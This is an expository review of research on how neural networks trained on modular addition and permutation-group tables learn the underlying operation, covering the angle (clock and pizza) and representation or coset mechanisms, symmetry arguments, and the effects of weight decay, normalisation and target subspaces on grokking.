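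Tomàs and colleagues explain this by symmetry. The original training set is unchanged if every (a, b) is swapped with (b, a), and the learned matrix contained little besides this swap. The swap makes each cell similar to its mirror image, but a diagonal cell is its own mirror image, so there is no other cell to copy from. Removing one cell at random breaks the symmetry. When they instead removed cells in mirrored pairs, which preserves it, accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs they removed. They have not proved that symmetry is the cause, and they found that a different starting matrix could also restore generalisation.

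They then started a machine with the swap already in its matrix and trained it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It never moved beyond that geometry. It got a held-out cell right exactly when the cell's mirror image was in the training set, so it filled in about half of the blanks using only the fact that a + b = b + a.

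## What counts as having found the rule

The rule behind an operation table can mean the table itself, a formula that generates it, or the procedure a network carries out to get its answers. One table can have many formulas. Modulo 5, for example, a + b and a⁵ + b⁵ give the same table, because every number equals its fifth power (2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2). Different procedures can also compute the same formula. A person could work out a + b modulo 5 by counting on their fingers, by adding and taking the remainder after dividing by 5, or by looking it up in a printed copy of the table.

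A perfect score on every cell shows only that the network produces the right table. If the experimenter held out some cells from training, the score also rules out a procedure that looks up stored training cells, but many other procedures remain possible. To find out which one a network uses, researchers examine its weights and internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

### Adding angles

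Networks that have learned modular addition usually represent each symbol as an angle. For example, the numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two angles then adds the numbers modulo p, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

A network can use several such circles at once. On circle k, the symbol a has the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes around k times. The number k is the circle's frequency. In Paccanaro and Hinton's polygon for arithmetic modulo 10, adding 1 was a turn of 108 degrees, so the frequency was 3.

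To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

S(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine in the sum equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, using both available frequencies, the right answer, 1, scores 2 and each wrong answer scores −0.5.

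| Candidate c | 2 + 4 − c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| **3** | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| **4** | 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

There are 48 frequencies modulo 97. With all of them, the right answer scores 48 and every other answer scores −0.5. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would then score only 0.002 more than the next-best answer.

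A few frequencies are a workable compromise. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 97 give it a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time.

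### Gromov's weights

Gromov wrote down explicit weights that carry out this procedure in a two-layer network. Each hidden unit adds one weight for the first symbol to one for the second, squares the sum, and passes the result to every answer c through a third weight. The three weights are

- cos(2πka/p + φ₁) for the first symbol a
- cos(2πkb/p + φ₂) for the second symbol b
- cos(2πkc/p + φ₃) for the answer c

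The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves. Gromov's condition is that in every hidden unit

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Apart from that, the phases are random. Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, and the product contains the cosine of the two angles added together. Multiplying by the third weight then gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

The condition removes the phases from this term, so all the hidden units add to the same score. The other terms keep their random phases and mostly cancel if there are enough units. The solution is therefore approximate, and its accuracy rises with the number of units. It is also very compact, because modulo 97, one frequency and two phases determine all 291 weights of each hidden unit.

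Gromov reports that both plain gradient descent and AdamW find approximately these weights. In his trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around 0. The networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones. Mohamadi and colleagues, who used the same architecture, write in a footnote that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution.

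Later evidence mostly favours Gromov's description. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each unit settled on a single frequency, all eleven frequencies appeared, and the phases met Gromov's condition. When they trained on 75% of the table instead, the weights moved towards this pattern while the network generalised. These runs used AdamW, so they do not show that Mohamadi and colleagues were wrong about their own runs.

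The network in this experiment used the same weights for both positions, so φ₁ and φ₂ were equal. As a result, some terms that cancel in Gromov's solution remain, and they raise the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b. In the idealised version that He and colleagues analyse, the scores for 2 + 4 modulo 5 are proportional to 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for the doubled inputs (4, and 8, which is 3 modulo 5), and −1 for 0 and 2. The right answer still has the highest score in every cell, so nobody could detect these extra peaks from the completed table.

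### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the angle procedure, based on a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The networks in that work used three to eight frequencies, according to McCracken and colleagues. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with naming this procedure the clock and finding a second one, the pizza.

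A clock adds the two symbols' angles directly, while a pizza takes the midpoint between their positions on the circle. For 2 + 4 modulo 5 at frequency 1, the symbols are at 144 and 288 degrees, and their midpoint is at 216 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 1. But the midpoint is only 0.31 of the radius from the centre, and it moves closer still as the two symbols approach opposite sides of the circle. The strength of a pizza's signal therefore depends on a − b, unlike a clock's.

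Zhong and colleagues argued that a network's architecture determines which procedure it learns. In their account, transformers learned the clock procedure when their attention, which combines information from different tokens, was adjustable, and the pizza procedure when it was fixed and uniform.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found almost no difference between the two kinds of transformer. They grouped the hidden units of 703 trained networks by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In both kinds of transformer, the inputs to a group formed the filled disc expected of a pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. This was true even of a "clock" that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does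 not arise naturally.

A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring). A disc is a flattened projection of a torus, and all the networks converted one or the other into approximately circular scores at the end. The dispute is therefore about the intermediate steps. The answer may depend on the network's depth, because McCracken and colleagues found that some hidden units in later layers of deeper transformers respond to the sum a + b, as a clock's would.

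McCracken and colleagues offer a broader description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, that covers both procedures. A number between 0 and 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 must be 10, because 7 × 13 = 91 and no other number in the range fits both remainders. A network could similarly combine several partial clues to find the answer.

A prime modulus such as 97 has no factors that could supply exact clues. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate ones. Each hidden unit responds to a range of answers that lie close together on its own circle, and only the right answer falls within the ranges for all the frequencies. In their tests on many moduli and several architectures, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact clues.

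The description leaves out how a network computes each clue, so it can be true of both the clock and the pizza algorithms. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use every available frequency. Adding an embedding layer or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Researchers can easily miss the procedure a network has learned, as work on modular multiplication shows. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes one group that trained transformers on this task and found that they used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Another group found the exponents of a generator in the weights. Both observations fit the same procedure. For a prime modulus, a network can place the exponents on a circle, and a simple wave over the exponents becomes a mix of many frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order. If the modulus is not prime,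 numbers other than zero also lack inverses. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a transformer then divides the inputs into separate classes and uses a different set of waves for each.

### Representations and cosets

The elements of S₅ are permutations, which do not fit on a circle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use matrices instead. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix ρ(a) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a ∘ b). For modular addition, these matrices can be rotations, so the angle procedure is a special case. The network would score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, much as Huh's model scores a statement.

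Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. A coset is the set produced by combining every element of a subgroup (a subset of a group that is itself a group) with one fixed element. For example, the permutations that move the first object to the fifth place form a coset. Stander and colleagues found that nearly every hidden unit took only a few different input values, which corresponded to cosets.

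Such a unit could, for example, test whether two permutations, carried out one after the other, move the first object to the fifth place. This happens exactly when the first permutation moves the object to the place from which the second permutation moves an object to the fifth. The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It adds the number for the place where the first permutation puts the object and subtracts the number for the place from which the second permutation fills the fifth. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. The 25 combinations of an object and a final place together identify every permutation in S₅.

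*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) connects the two accounts. In networks trained on S₅, the representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. One such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A hidden unit's response to a permutation depends only on where the permutation sends one of these vectors, so the response takes at most five values. The permutations that send the vector to the same place form a coset. A researcher would therefore find either a representation or cosets in the same network, depending on whether they looked for matrices or for repeated values.

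Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying all 14,400 inputs. The program was three times as fast as trying them all, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is stronger evidence for an explanation than a resemblance between weights and a formula, but it covers fewer than half of the networks.

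*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) says that Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts, but they claimed only to have taken a step towards doing so. In November 2026, *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* still cited the dispute as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned.

Theory has since given the representation account firmer support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, each hidden unit in an idealised two-layer network settles on one irreducible representation (one that does not split into smaller ones), possibly along with its complex conjugate. The proof assumes training on the complete table, so it explains the form of the procedure but not how a network could find it from half of the cells.

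*Learning Words in Groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) extends the analysis to longer formulas such as a ∘ b ∘ a. The paper treats the whole table as a three-way array and shows that representations often provide a compact way to build it. Gromov's weights and the matrices of Chughtai, Chan and Nanda are the solutions for the simplest formula, a ∘ b. On the group S₄, networks trained on 70% of the table for a ∘ b ∘ a reached a median held-out accuracy of 98%.

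### How much group theory a network learns

A network could carry out a group's operation without having any of the concepts mathematicians use to describe groups. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for three of these concepts: commutativity, subgroups and the identity element e, for which g ∘ e = e ∘ g = g. They trained transformers and simpler fully connected networks on seven cyclic groups with 64 to 512 elements, on S₄, S₅ and S₆, and on five dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. They tracked how accuracy changed during training, tested the networks on symbols absent from training, and examined the networks' internal activity.

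To test for commutativity, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often a network gave the same answer to the mirrored cells (a, b) and (b, a), whether or not the answer was right. They compared this with its agreement on other pairs of cells that should have equal answers. In transformers trained on addition modulo 100, agreement early in training fell less on mirrored cells than on the other pairs, and it recovered sooner. Mirrored cells also produced more similar internal activity. With a symbol absent from training, agreement stayed above chance but did not recover. They call each result relatively weak evidence and conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one.

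A network's commutativity may come partly from its architecture. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a transformer uses the same embedding for a symbol in either position, which makes the symmetry easier to learn. The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 did not have to learn it at all, because it added the two inputs before doing anything else and so could not give different answers to (a, b) and (b, a). Early in training, it got held-out cells right when their mirror images were in the training set and failed on the others.

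Kvinge and colleagues looked for subgroups in a network's internal activity using a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. They used the probe to predict whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup, which the network's training data did not label. The probe generally did much better on real subgroups, such as the rotations in a dihedral group, than on random sets of the same size.

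However, the results varied between runs, and some networks that predicted the group operation accurately had probe scores close to chance. On S₅, the probe could not detect the subgroup of even permutations in transformers that learned the table within 20 to 50 passes through the data, but it could in those that took more than 100. Two networks that complete the table identically can therefore differ in how much of the group's structure a researcher can extract from them.

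Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treated the identity element, e, as special. Accuracy on cells containing e rose at the same time as accuracy on the other cells. No network reliably gave g ∘ e = g for a symbol g absent from training. They leave open whether the networks had not learned the concept or the tests failed to detect it. They also note that a special rule for e would save little work, since it covers only 2n − 1 of a table's n² cells, or 199 of 10,000 for addition modulo 100.

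### Symbols absent from training

The failure on absent symbols has a more basic explanation. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) considers a language in which two-letter words are valid only if the letters match. A learner sees examples such as AA (valid) and GA (invalid), but none containing Y or Z. Most people would then accept YY and reject YZ.

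Let σ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position, and let L(D, w) be the score that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Suppose that applying σ to both the data and the word leaves the score unchanged. Applying σ to D changes nothing, because D contains no Y or Z, so

L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), σ(YY)) = L(D, YZ)

The learner must give YY and YZ the same score. If training involves chance, their average scores must be the same. Tupper and Shahriari checked this with one-hot inputs and networks of one to three hidden layers, repeating each test 40 times. Networks with one hidden layer gave AA a score near 1, but YY and ZZ only about 0.3, and adding layers did not help.

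The same argument applies to g ∘ e. Suppose t symbols never appear as inputs in training. Swapping two of them leaves the training set unchanged, so a learner unaffected by renaming the inputs has the same chance of answering g to h ∘ e as to g ∘ e. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that gradient descent from independent random weights is such a learner. For a given input, the chances of all possible answers add to 1, so the learner's average accuracy on g ∘ e over the t absent symbols cannot exceed 1/t.

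If only one symbol is absent, a person could fill in its row and column by elimination, since every other row and column lacks just one answer. A network with separate weights for inputs and answers cannot use this information to place the symbol on the network's circles, because the symbol's input coordinate is always 0 in training and so the training errors never correct the weights attached to it.

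Kvinge and colleagues' test with absent symbols is therefore poor evidence about whether a network has learned the concept of an identity. A network could treat e as special and still fail, because nothing in its training connects the input g with the answer g. Commutativity is different because a network can give (g, a) and (a, g) the same answer without having learned what g stands for.

Networks do learn about identity elements when the task requires it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a transformer on sequences of 200 facts from small groups and randomly reassigned the symbols for each sequence. A letter might stand for the identity in one sequence and a rotation in the next, so the network could not learn a fixed angle for any letter.

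This transformer learned to recognise an identity from the facts it was given, and when recognising the identity was enough to answer, it was right at least 99% of the time. It also learned to copy the answer from a mirrored fact and to eliminate answers that would repeat a symbol, as a solver of the letter puzzle does. It was almost perfect on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data, but when the answer depended on chaining facts by associativity, its accuracy was only about 60%.

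### Is it discovery?

The case against calling this discovery is that a network trained on one table learns much less than people mean by knowing how to add. Someone who understands addition knows that x + 0 = x for any x, including numbers they have never seen. The network's procedure covers only the symbols in its training set, and researchers have found little or no evidence that it includes the idea of an identity. Several procedures are possible, and experts have disagreed about which one a given network uses, whereas AlquBoj and colleagues' statement that the network must internalise the algorithm suggests a single, known procedure.

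One reply is that "finding the rule" should mean only finding a compact procedure that is correct on every cell. A person who learned addition modulo 97 from a table of arbitrary symbols could not say how to add a new symbol either, because the table contains no information about it. On this view, it also doesn't matter that the network adds angles instead of dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder, since both procedures are correct and far shorter than a list of 9,409 answers.

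The second view has the advantage of being testable. Researchers can count a network's errors over the whole table, and Wu and colleagues' programs show that a good description of the procedure can make it quicker to guarantee the result. By that standard, networks have discovered rules for modular addition and for some other groups. These rules let them combine familiar symbols in new ways but do not extend to new symbols, and a perfect score is no reason to credit the networks with the general concept of addition or of a group.

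## What makes a trained network choose one completion

Whatever procedure a network ends up using, training could have led to a different completion that fits the training cells just as well. Operation tables make this choice easy to observe, because a network that has fitted its training cells scores 100% on them whichever completion it has learned, and its answers in the held-out cells show which one. With photographs, a change to a network can raise its test score by improving its fit to the training data or by making it less sensitive to mislabelled pictures. With a noise-free table, an experimenter can keep the training cells fixed, change one thing about the network or its training, and see whether the network tends to learn a different completion.

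Every training run ends after some number of steps, which complicates the comparison. A network that fails on the held-out cells may be biased towards a wrong completion, or it may need more training to reach the right one.

### How much of the table a network needs

In 2022, Power and colleagues did this with their twelve tables. They trained the transformer on different fractions of each table, ran each experiment three times, and recorded the best held-out accuracy within 100,000 steps.

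Transformers tended to need less of the table to learn operations that ignore the order of the inputs, such as a + b and a² + ab + b², than similar operations that don't, such as a − b and a² + ab + b² + a. For a network with separate weights for the two positions, subtraction is just addition with the second input relabelled, so the advantage of addition must come from the transformer. It uses the same embeddings for both positions, so it can make its output independent of order by ignoring the signals that mark position.

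The transformer never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table, with only about 470 cells left to fill in. But it did generalise on the operation that switches between division and subtraction depending on b. That operation does not form a group, so the transformer's bias extends beyond groups.

Networks trained on less of the table took much longer to generalise. For S₅, when the training set was between about 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed (144 cells) raised the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell as the training set shrank.

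Power and colleagues also compared training methods on S₅, including different learning rates, added noise, weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Every method fitted the training cells. Weight decay helped most with the rest of the table, where the network needed less than half as many training cells to generalise as it did with most other methods. Noise also helped, and the learning rate had to be within a range of about a factor of ten. Some networks generalised without weight decay or noise, but only when trained on a large share of the table. Weight decay therefore seems to strengthen a tendency to generalise that the networks already had to some degree.

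In one variant, weight decay pulled each weight towards its starting value instead of towards zero, which also helped, but less. Power and colleagues concluded that small weights suit these tasks, and that this explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay.

### Why small weights favour the rule

In Mohamadi and colleagues' two-stage account of grokking, a network first behaves like a fixed kernel and only later changes its features. Even a weak penalty on large weights eventually leads to this change. To generalise, a network that fits the training cells with small weights needs a much smaller share of the table than a kernel method does.

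The proof of the claim about small weights covers networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. In the classification task, the network receives a and b and must output a + b modulo p. In the regression task, it receives a, b and c and must output p if a + b = c modulo p and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Possible examples | Examples a fixed kernel needs | Examples that suffice with small weights |
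|---|---|---|---|
| **Regression** | p³ | A constant share of p³ | About p² |
| **Classification** | p² | A constant share of p² | About p^(5/3) |

The regression result assumes at least 8p hidden units and zero training error. It also assumes that the largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest value possible for a network with zero training error. Let n be the number of independently drawn training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error over all triples, divided by the error from always outputting 0, is then at most a constant times

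(p²/n) × (log³ n + log(1/δ)/p)

The classification result is the earlier margin theorem. It assumes a margin within a constant factor of the largest possible, and between 8p and a fixed multiple of p hidden units. The share of wrong cells is then at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

These bounds describe how the need for data grows with p, but they guarantee little for a table of ordinary size. For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 cells. Even without the omitted factors, the classification bound for 4,704 training cells allows an error rate of 66%. The regression bound is even weaker, allowing more than 26 times the error of always outputting 0 if its constant is 1 and n equals p³.

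Mohamadi and colleagues construct a network with 8p hidden units that adds perfectly, with no weight larger than 1 for any p. Because addition does not need large weights, a preference for small ones could favour it. The same construction works for a renamed addition table if the weights are rearranged to match.

The theorems do not show that training finds such a network. In experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found networks that generalised, and their largest weight did not grow with p. Mohamadi and colleagues also cite a proof that connects their condition to AdamW. When AdamW uses all the training cells at every step, it can settle only at candidate solutions to the problem of minimising the training loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

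#### Tests of the two stages

If kernel-like behaviour early in training causes the delay, starting with very small weights should remove the delay. Such weights have to grow a great deal before the network can fit its training cells, and its features change as they grow. Mohamadi and colleagues found that training and held-out accuracy rose together when the initial weights were small enough, but the network took longer to generalise than with ordinary initial weights.

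*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* gives further evidence that a network's features can improve after it has fitted the training cells. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, a network with 512 hidden units got every training cell right from step 4,500 to step 12,000, and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The experimenters also fitted a separate output layer to the training cells alone, without installing it in the network. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy over 3,000 steps before the network did, so the hidden features could already support the right answers. The training algorithm took steps of a fixed length however small the gradient was, unlike in most grokking experiments.

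The two-stage account is controversial for transformers. An earlier group had made networks more or less kernel-like by multiplying their outputs by a constant α and dividing the learning rate by α². Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that this test is misleading when the training algorithm is AdamW. AdamW already rescales its steps, so dividing the learning rate changes the actual step size. It also changes the weight decay, ηλw. A larger α delayed generalisation when they divided the learning rate, but brought it forward when they kept the learning rate constant. The features of their transformers changed throughout training, with no separate stage in which they stayed fixed.

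This objection concerns what happens before a network generalises, so it is not evidence against a preference for small weights. In the same experiments, stronger weight decay made the transformers generalise sooner.

### When the rule has exceptions

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data in which some answers followed the rule and others were wrong. In one experiment, they trained on half of the addition table modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training answers, about 1,650 of them, with random symbols. The addition table is no longer a completion because it disagrees with the corrupted cells. One possible completion is the addition table with about 1,650 exceptions.

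Even without weight decay, which penalises large weights, a network with 500 hidden units reproduced the wrong answers it was trained on in the corrupted cells and added correctly in nearly all of the held-out cells. It could represent the many exceptions that quus-like completions require, yet it made almost none beyond those in its training data.

Weight decay also made the network stop reproducing the corrupted answers. With λ = 5, it returned the true sum in some of the corrupted cells. With λ = 15, it did so in nearly all of them, so its training accuracy settled at about 65% while its held-out accuracy was 100%. This network first fitted the corrupted answers and later unlearned them. With λ = 20, the network generalised and then lost all it had learned, because the decay shrank its weights towards zero.

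When the training set was too small, or too many of its answers were wrong, the network memorised all the answers instead of learning the rule, and its outputs for the held-out cells were no better than guesses.

Doshi and colleagues identified which hidden units generalised and which memorised the corrupted cells. In the network without weight decay, some units had periodic weights, as in Gromov's solution, and others did not. Removing the least periodic units first lowered accuracy on the corrupted cells, while held-out accuracy stayed high. When the most periodic units were removed first, held-out accuracy fell but the network still fit the corrupted cells.

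With strong weight decay or dropout, almost all the units became periodic. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output during training, the non-periodic units remained but had less influence on the network's output. Weight decay plausibly favours periodic units because each one helps with every cell in the table, whereas the weights that store an exception help with only one cell and incur just as large a penalty.

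A one-layer transformer and a network with three layers behaved similarly, but they corrected all the corrupted cells only with weight decay.

### A destination computed in advance

A preference for small weights is not enough to predict what a network's solution will look like. In a December 2026 paper, Jeong and colleagues worked out the form of the solution for group tables before training.

The one-hot inputs for S₅ span a space of 120 dimensions. Each irreducible representation of the group corresponds to one part of this space, and the matrix that projects onto that part is

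P = (d/120) × Σ χ(g)L_g, summed over all 120 permutations g

Here d is the size of the representation's matrices, χ(g) is the trace of the matrix for g, and L_g is the rearrangement that replaces every symbol x with g ∘ x. All of this comes from the multiplication table. For modular addition, the same method gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency, which trace the circles that networks use.

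S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A representation with matrices of size d accounts for a part with d² dimensions, and these dimensions add up to 120. Jeong and colleagues prove that only these parts and their combinations respect the symmetry of the task, which means they stay the same when every symbol is multiplied by a fixed element on either side.

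A usable part must also distinguish all the elements of the group, and the network needs the entire part. The two smallest parts of S₅ that qualify have 16 dimensions each, one for each representation by 4 × 4 matrices. Jeong and colleagues call such a part a target subspace.

#### What happens in other subspaces

Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings and output weights of a network with one hidden layer to the target subspace, which cut the median time to generalise on S₅ from 64,050 steps to 150. Ordinary runs fitted their training cells within 400 steps, so nearly all of the 64,050 steps were a delay between fitting and generalising. Other small subspaces did not work as well.

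| Subspace | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole space** | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| **Target subspace** | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| **Random subspace** | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| **Main directions of a trained network** | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| **Half of the target subspace** | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |

The speed-up therefore does not come from having fewer dimensions, and it does not depend on weight decay. Without weight decay, the confined network generalised after 200 steps, while ordinary networks failed to generalise within 100,000. This suggests that weight decay matters in ordinary runs because it helps the network reach a suitable subspace, and that a network already in one does not need it.

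Some parts of the space contain too little information to determine the answer. For example, one one-dimensional representation of S₅ gives 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. A network that uses only this parity can determine whether the answer is even or odd, but that leaves 60 equally common candidates, so it can't get more than one sixtieth of the table right, however long it trains. In each of ten runs, the network got exactly 149 of the 8,640 held-out cells right, or 1.7%. This is slightly more than a sixtieth because a random split does not hold out every answer equally often.

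Jeong and colleagues tested 163 restrictions of this kind on 17 groups, and no network exceeded the limit for its own held-out cells. No network could have, because the limit is a theorem about missing information. They acknowledge that these experiments do not test their main claim that a network spends the delay searching for the target subspace.

#### What happens in unaltered runs

Better evidence for the search comes from 20 runs in which the researchers only took measurements. They calculated the share of the embeddings' total squared size that lay in the target subspace. A random start gives about 13%. The median share was about 55% when the networks first reached 95% held-out accuracy and about 91% by the end of training.

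They also split the network's scores into a part that the group's representations explain and a remainder that mostly reflected memorised cells. At step 10,000, parity made up 96% of the explained part. For much of the delay, the network thus had some correct structure, but with parity alone it could not get more than one cell in sixty right.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the movement towards the target subspace causes generalisation by pausing 20 runs at step 5,000, rotating the embeddings towards that subspace, and resuming training. The networks then generalised 2.4 times as fast as in the unaltered runs. An equally large rotation towards a random subspace made them only 1.1 times as fast.

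The starting position mattered in a regular way too. If α is the initial share of the embeddings in the target subspace, the number of steps to generalisation followed

steps = t₀ + C/α^q

with q about 3.2. When the researchers fitted this curve only to runs with a head start, it predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, within 1.4% of the actual median. They have no established explanation for the formula, and q varied from 3.16 to 4.18 across fits and splits.

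In eight of the 20 unaltered runs, the final share of the embedding in the target subspace was only 33% to 57%, less than the theory predicts, yet these networks still filled in the table. Reaching the target subspace is therefore common and helpful, but a network can generalise with much of its embedding elsewhere. It is also unclear why all 20 runs favoured the same one of the two 16-dimensional subspaces. Giving the other a slight initial advantage reversed the choice in some runs.

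### Normalisation, depth and activation

Researchers have also varied parts of the network. Singh and colleagues studied layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers inside the network to a standard average and spread. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with five runs for each design.

Transformers generalised fastest with normalisation just before the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. Also normalising the inputs to attention slowed generalisation, and normalising only those inputs was barely better than no normalisation. All these versions learned periodic embeddings.

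In attention, lists called queries and keys determine how much each token counts, and lists called values hold the content passed on. Singh and colleagues found that normalising only the values sped up generalisation considerably. When they normalised only the queries and keys, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes through the training cells. Their explanation is that the feed-forward part can memorise cells by relying on the overall size of its input, which normalisation removes. In networks without normalisation, removing this information raised the training loss sharply during memorisation, but less once the network generalised.

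*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied several design choices on addition modulo 97, with 20% of the addition table used for training. Weight decay mattered most. The results below are from three runs at each setting, using a network with four hidden layers trained by gradient descent with momentum.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean delay after fitting, in steps |
|---|---|---|
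| **0.00001** | 0 of 3 | |
| **0.00005** | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| **0.0001** | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| **0.0005** | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| **0.001** | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| **0.002** | 0 of 3 | |

With a weight decay of 0.002, the network could not fit its training cells. A transformer trained with AdamW did best at λ = 5, 5,000 times the other network's best value of 0.001. The two algorithms apply weight decay differently, so these values do not measure how strongly training favours small weights in each network.

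The results for depth are harder to interpret. Networks with two hidden layers generalised in four of five runs, those with four layers in none, and those with eight layers in three. The eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and had layer normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. Four-layer networks generalised in all five runs when the experimenters made them wider and used a higher learning rate and less weight decay. The failures at four layers are therefore weak evidence about the effect of depth.

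The effect of the activation function, which a hidden unit applies to its input, also depended on the other settings. With the stronger weight decay, networks generalised in two of five runs with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and in none with the smooth function GELU. In the wider networks with weaker decay, every run generalised with either function, after a mean delay of 45,600 steps for GELU and 196,800 for ReLU.

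### Is the bias general or specific to cyclic groups?

Most of these experiments used modular addition, so a change that helps there might help only with cyclic groups. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this with a transformer that keeps its internal vectors at length 1 from layer to layer, so it can store information only in their direction. The design also limits the size of the output scores.

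Yildirim used 30% of each table for training and ran every experiment ten times. Each figure below is the mean number of passes through the training cells before the network generalised.

| Operation | Ordinary transformer | Spherical transformer |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition modulo 113** | 54,160 | 2,400 |
| **Multiplication modulo 113** | 28,220 | 2,320 |
| **S₅** | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | Never (0 of 10 runs) |

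The settings differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On S₅, the spherical networks fitted their training cells but stayed near chance on the other cells for all 100,000 passes.

The success on multiplication is not independent evidence of a general bias, because multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112 with the symbols renamed, apart from the cells that contain 0. The same applies to multiplication modulo 97 in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. The study left out the zeros, so for a network with abstract symbols the task was exactly addition modulo 96, although the paper presents it as qualitatively different. At its best weight decay, the four-layer network had nearly the same delay on both tasks, 24,800 steps for multiplication and 26,800 for addition.

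Yildirim explains the failure on S₅ by saying that a sphere suits the circles of modular addition but not the more complicated structure of permutations. The experiment shows that the design does not help with every group, but this explanation is incomplete. The representations of S₅ can use matrices that preserve lengths, and these also lie on a sphere because all such matrices of a given size have the same sum of squared entries. Yildirim does not claim that a sphere is incompatible with these representations, and the difficulty may lie in reaching them through training.

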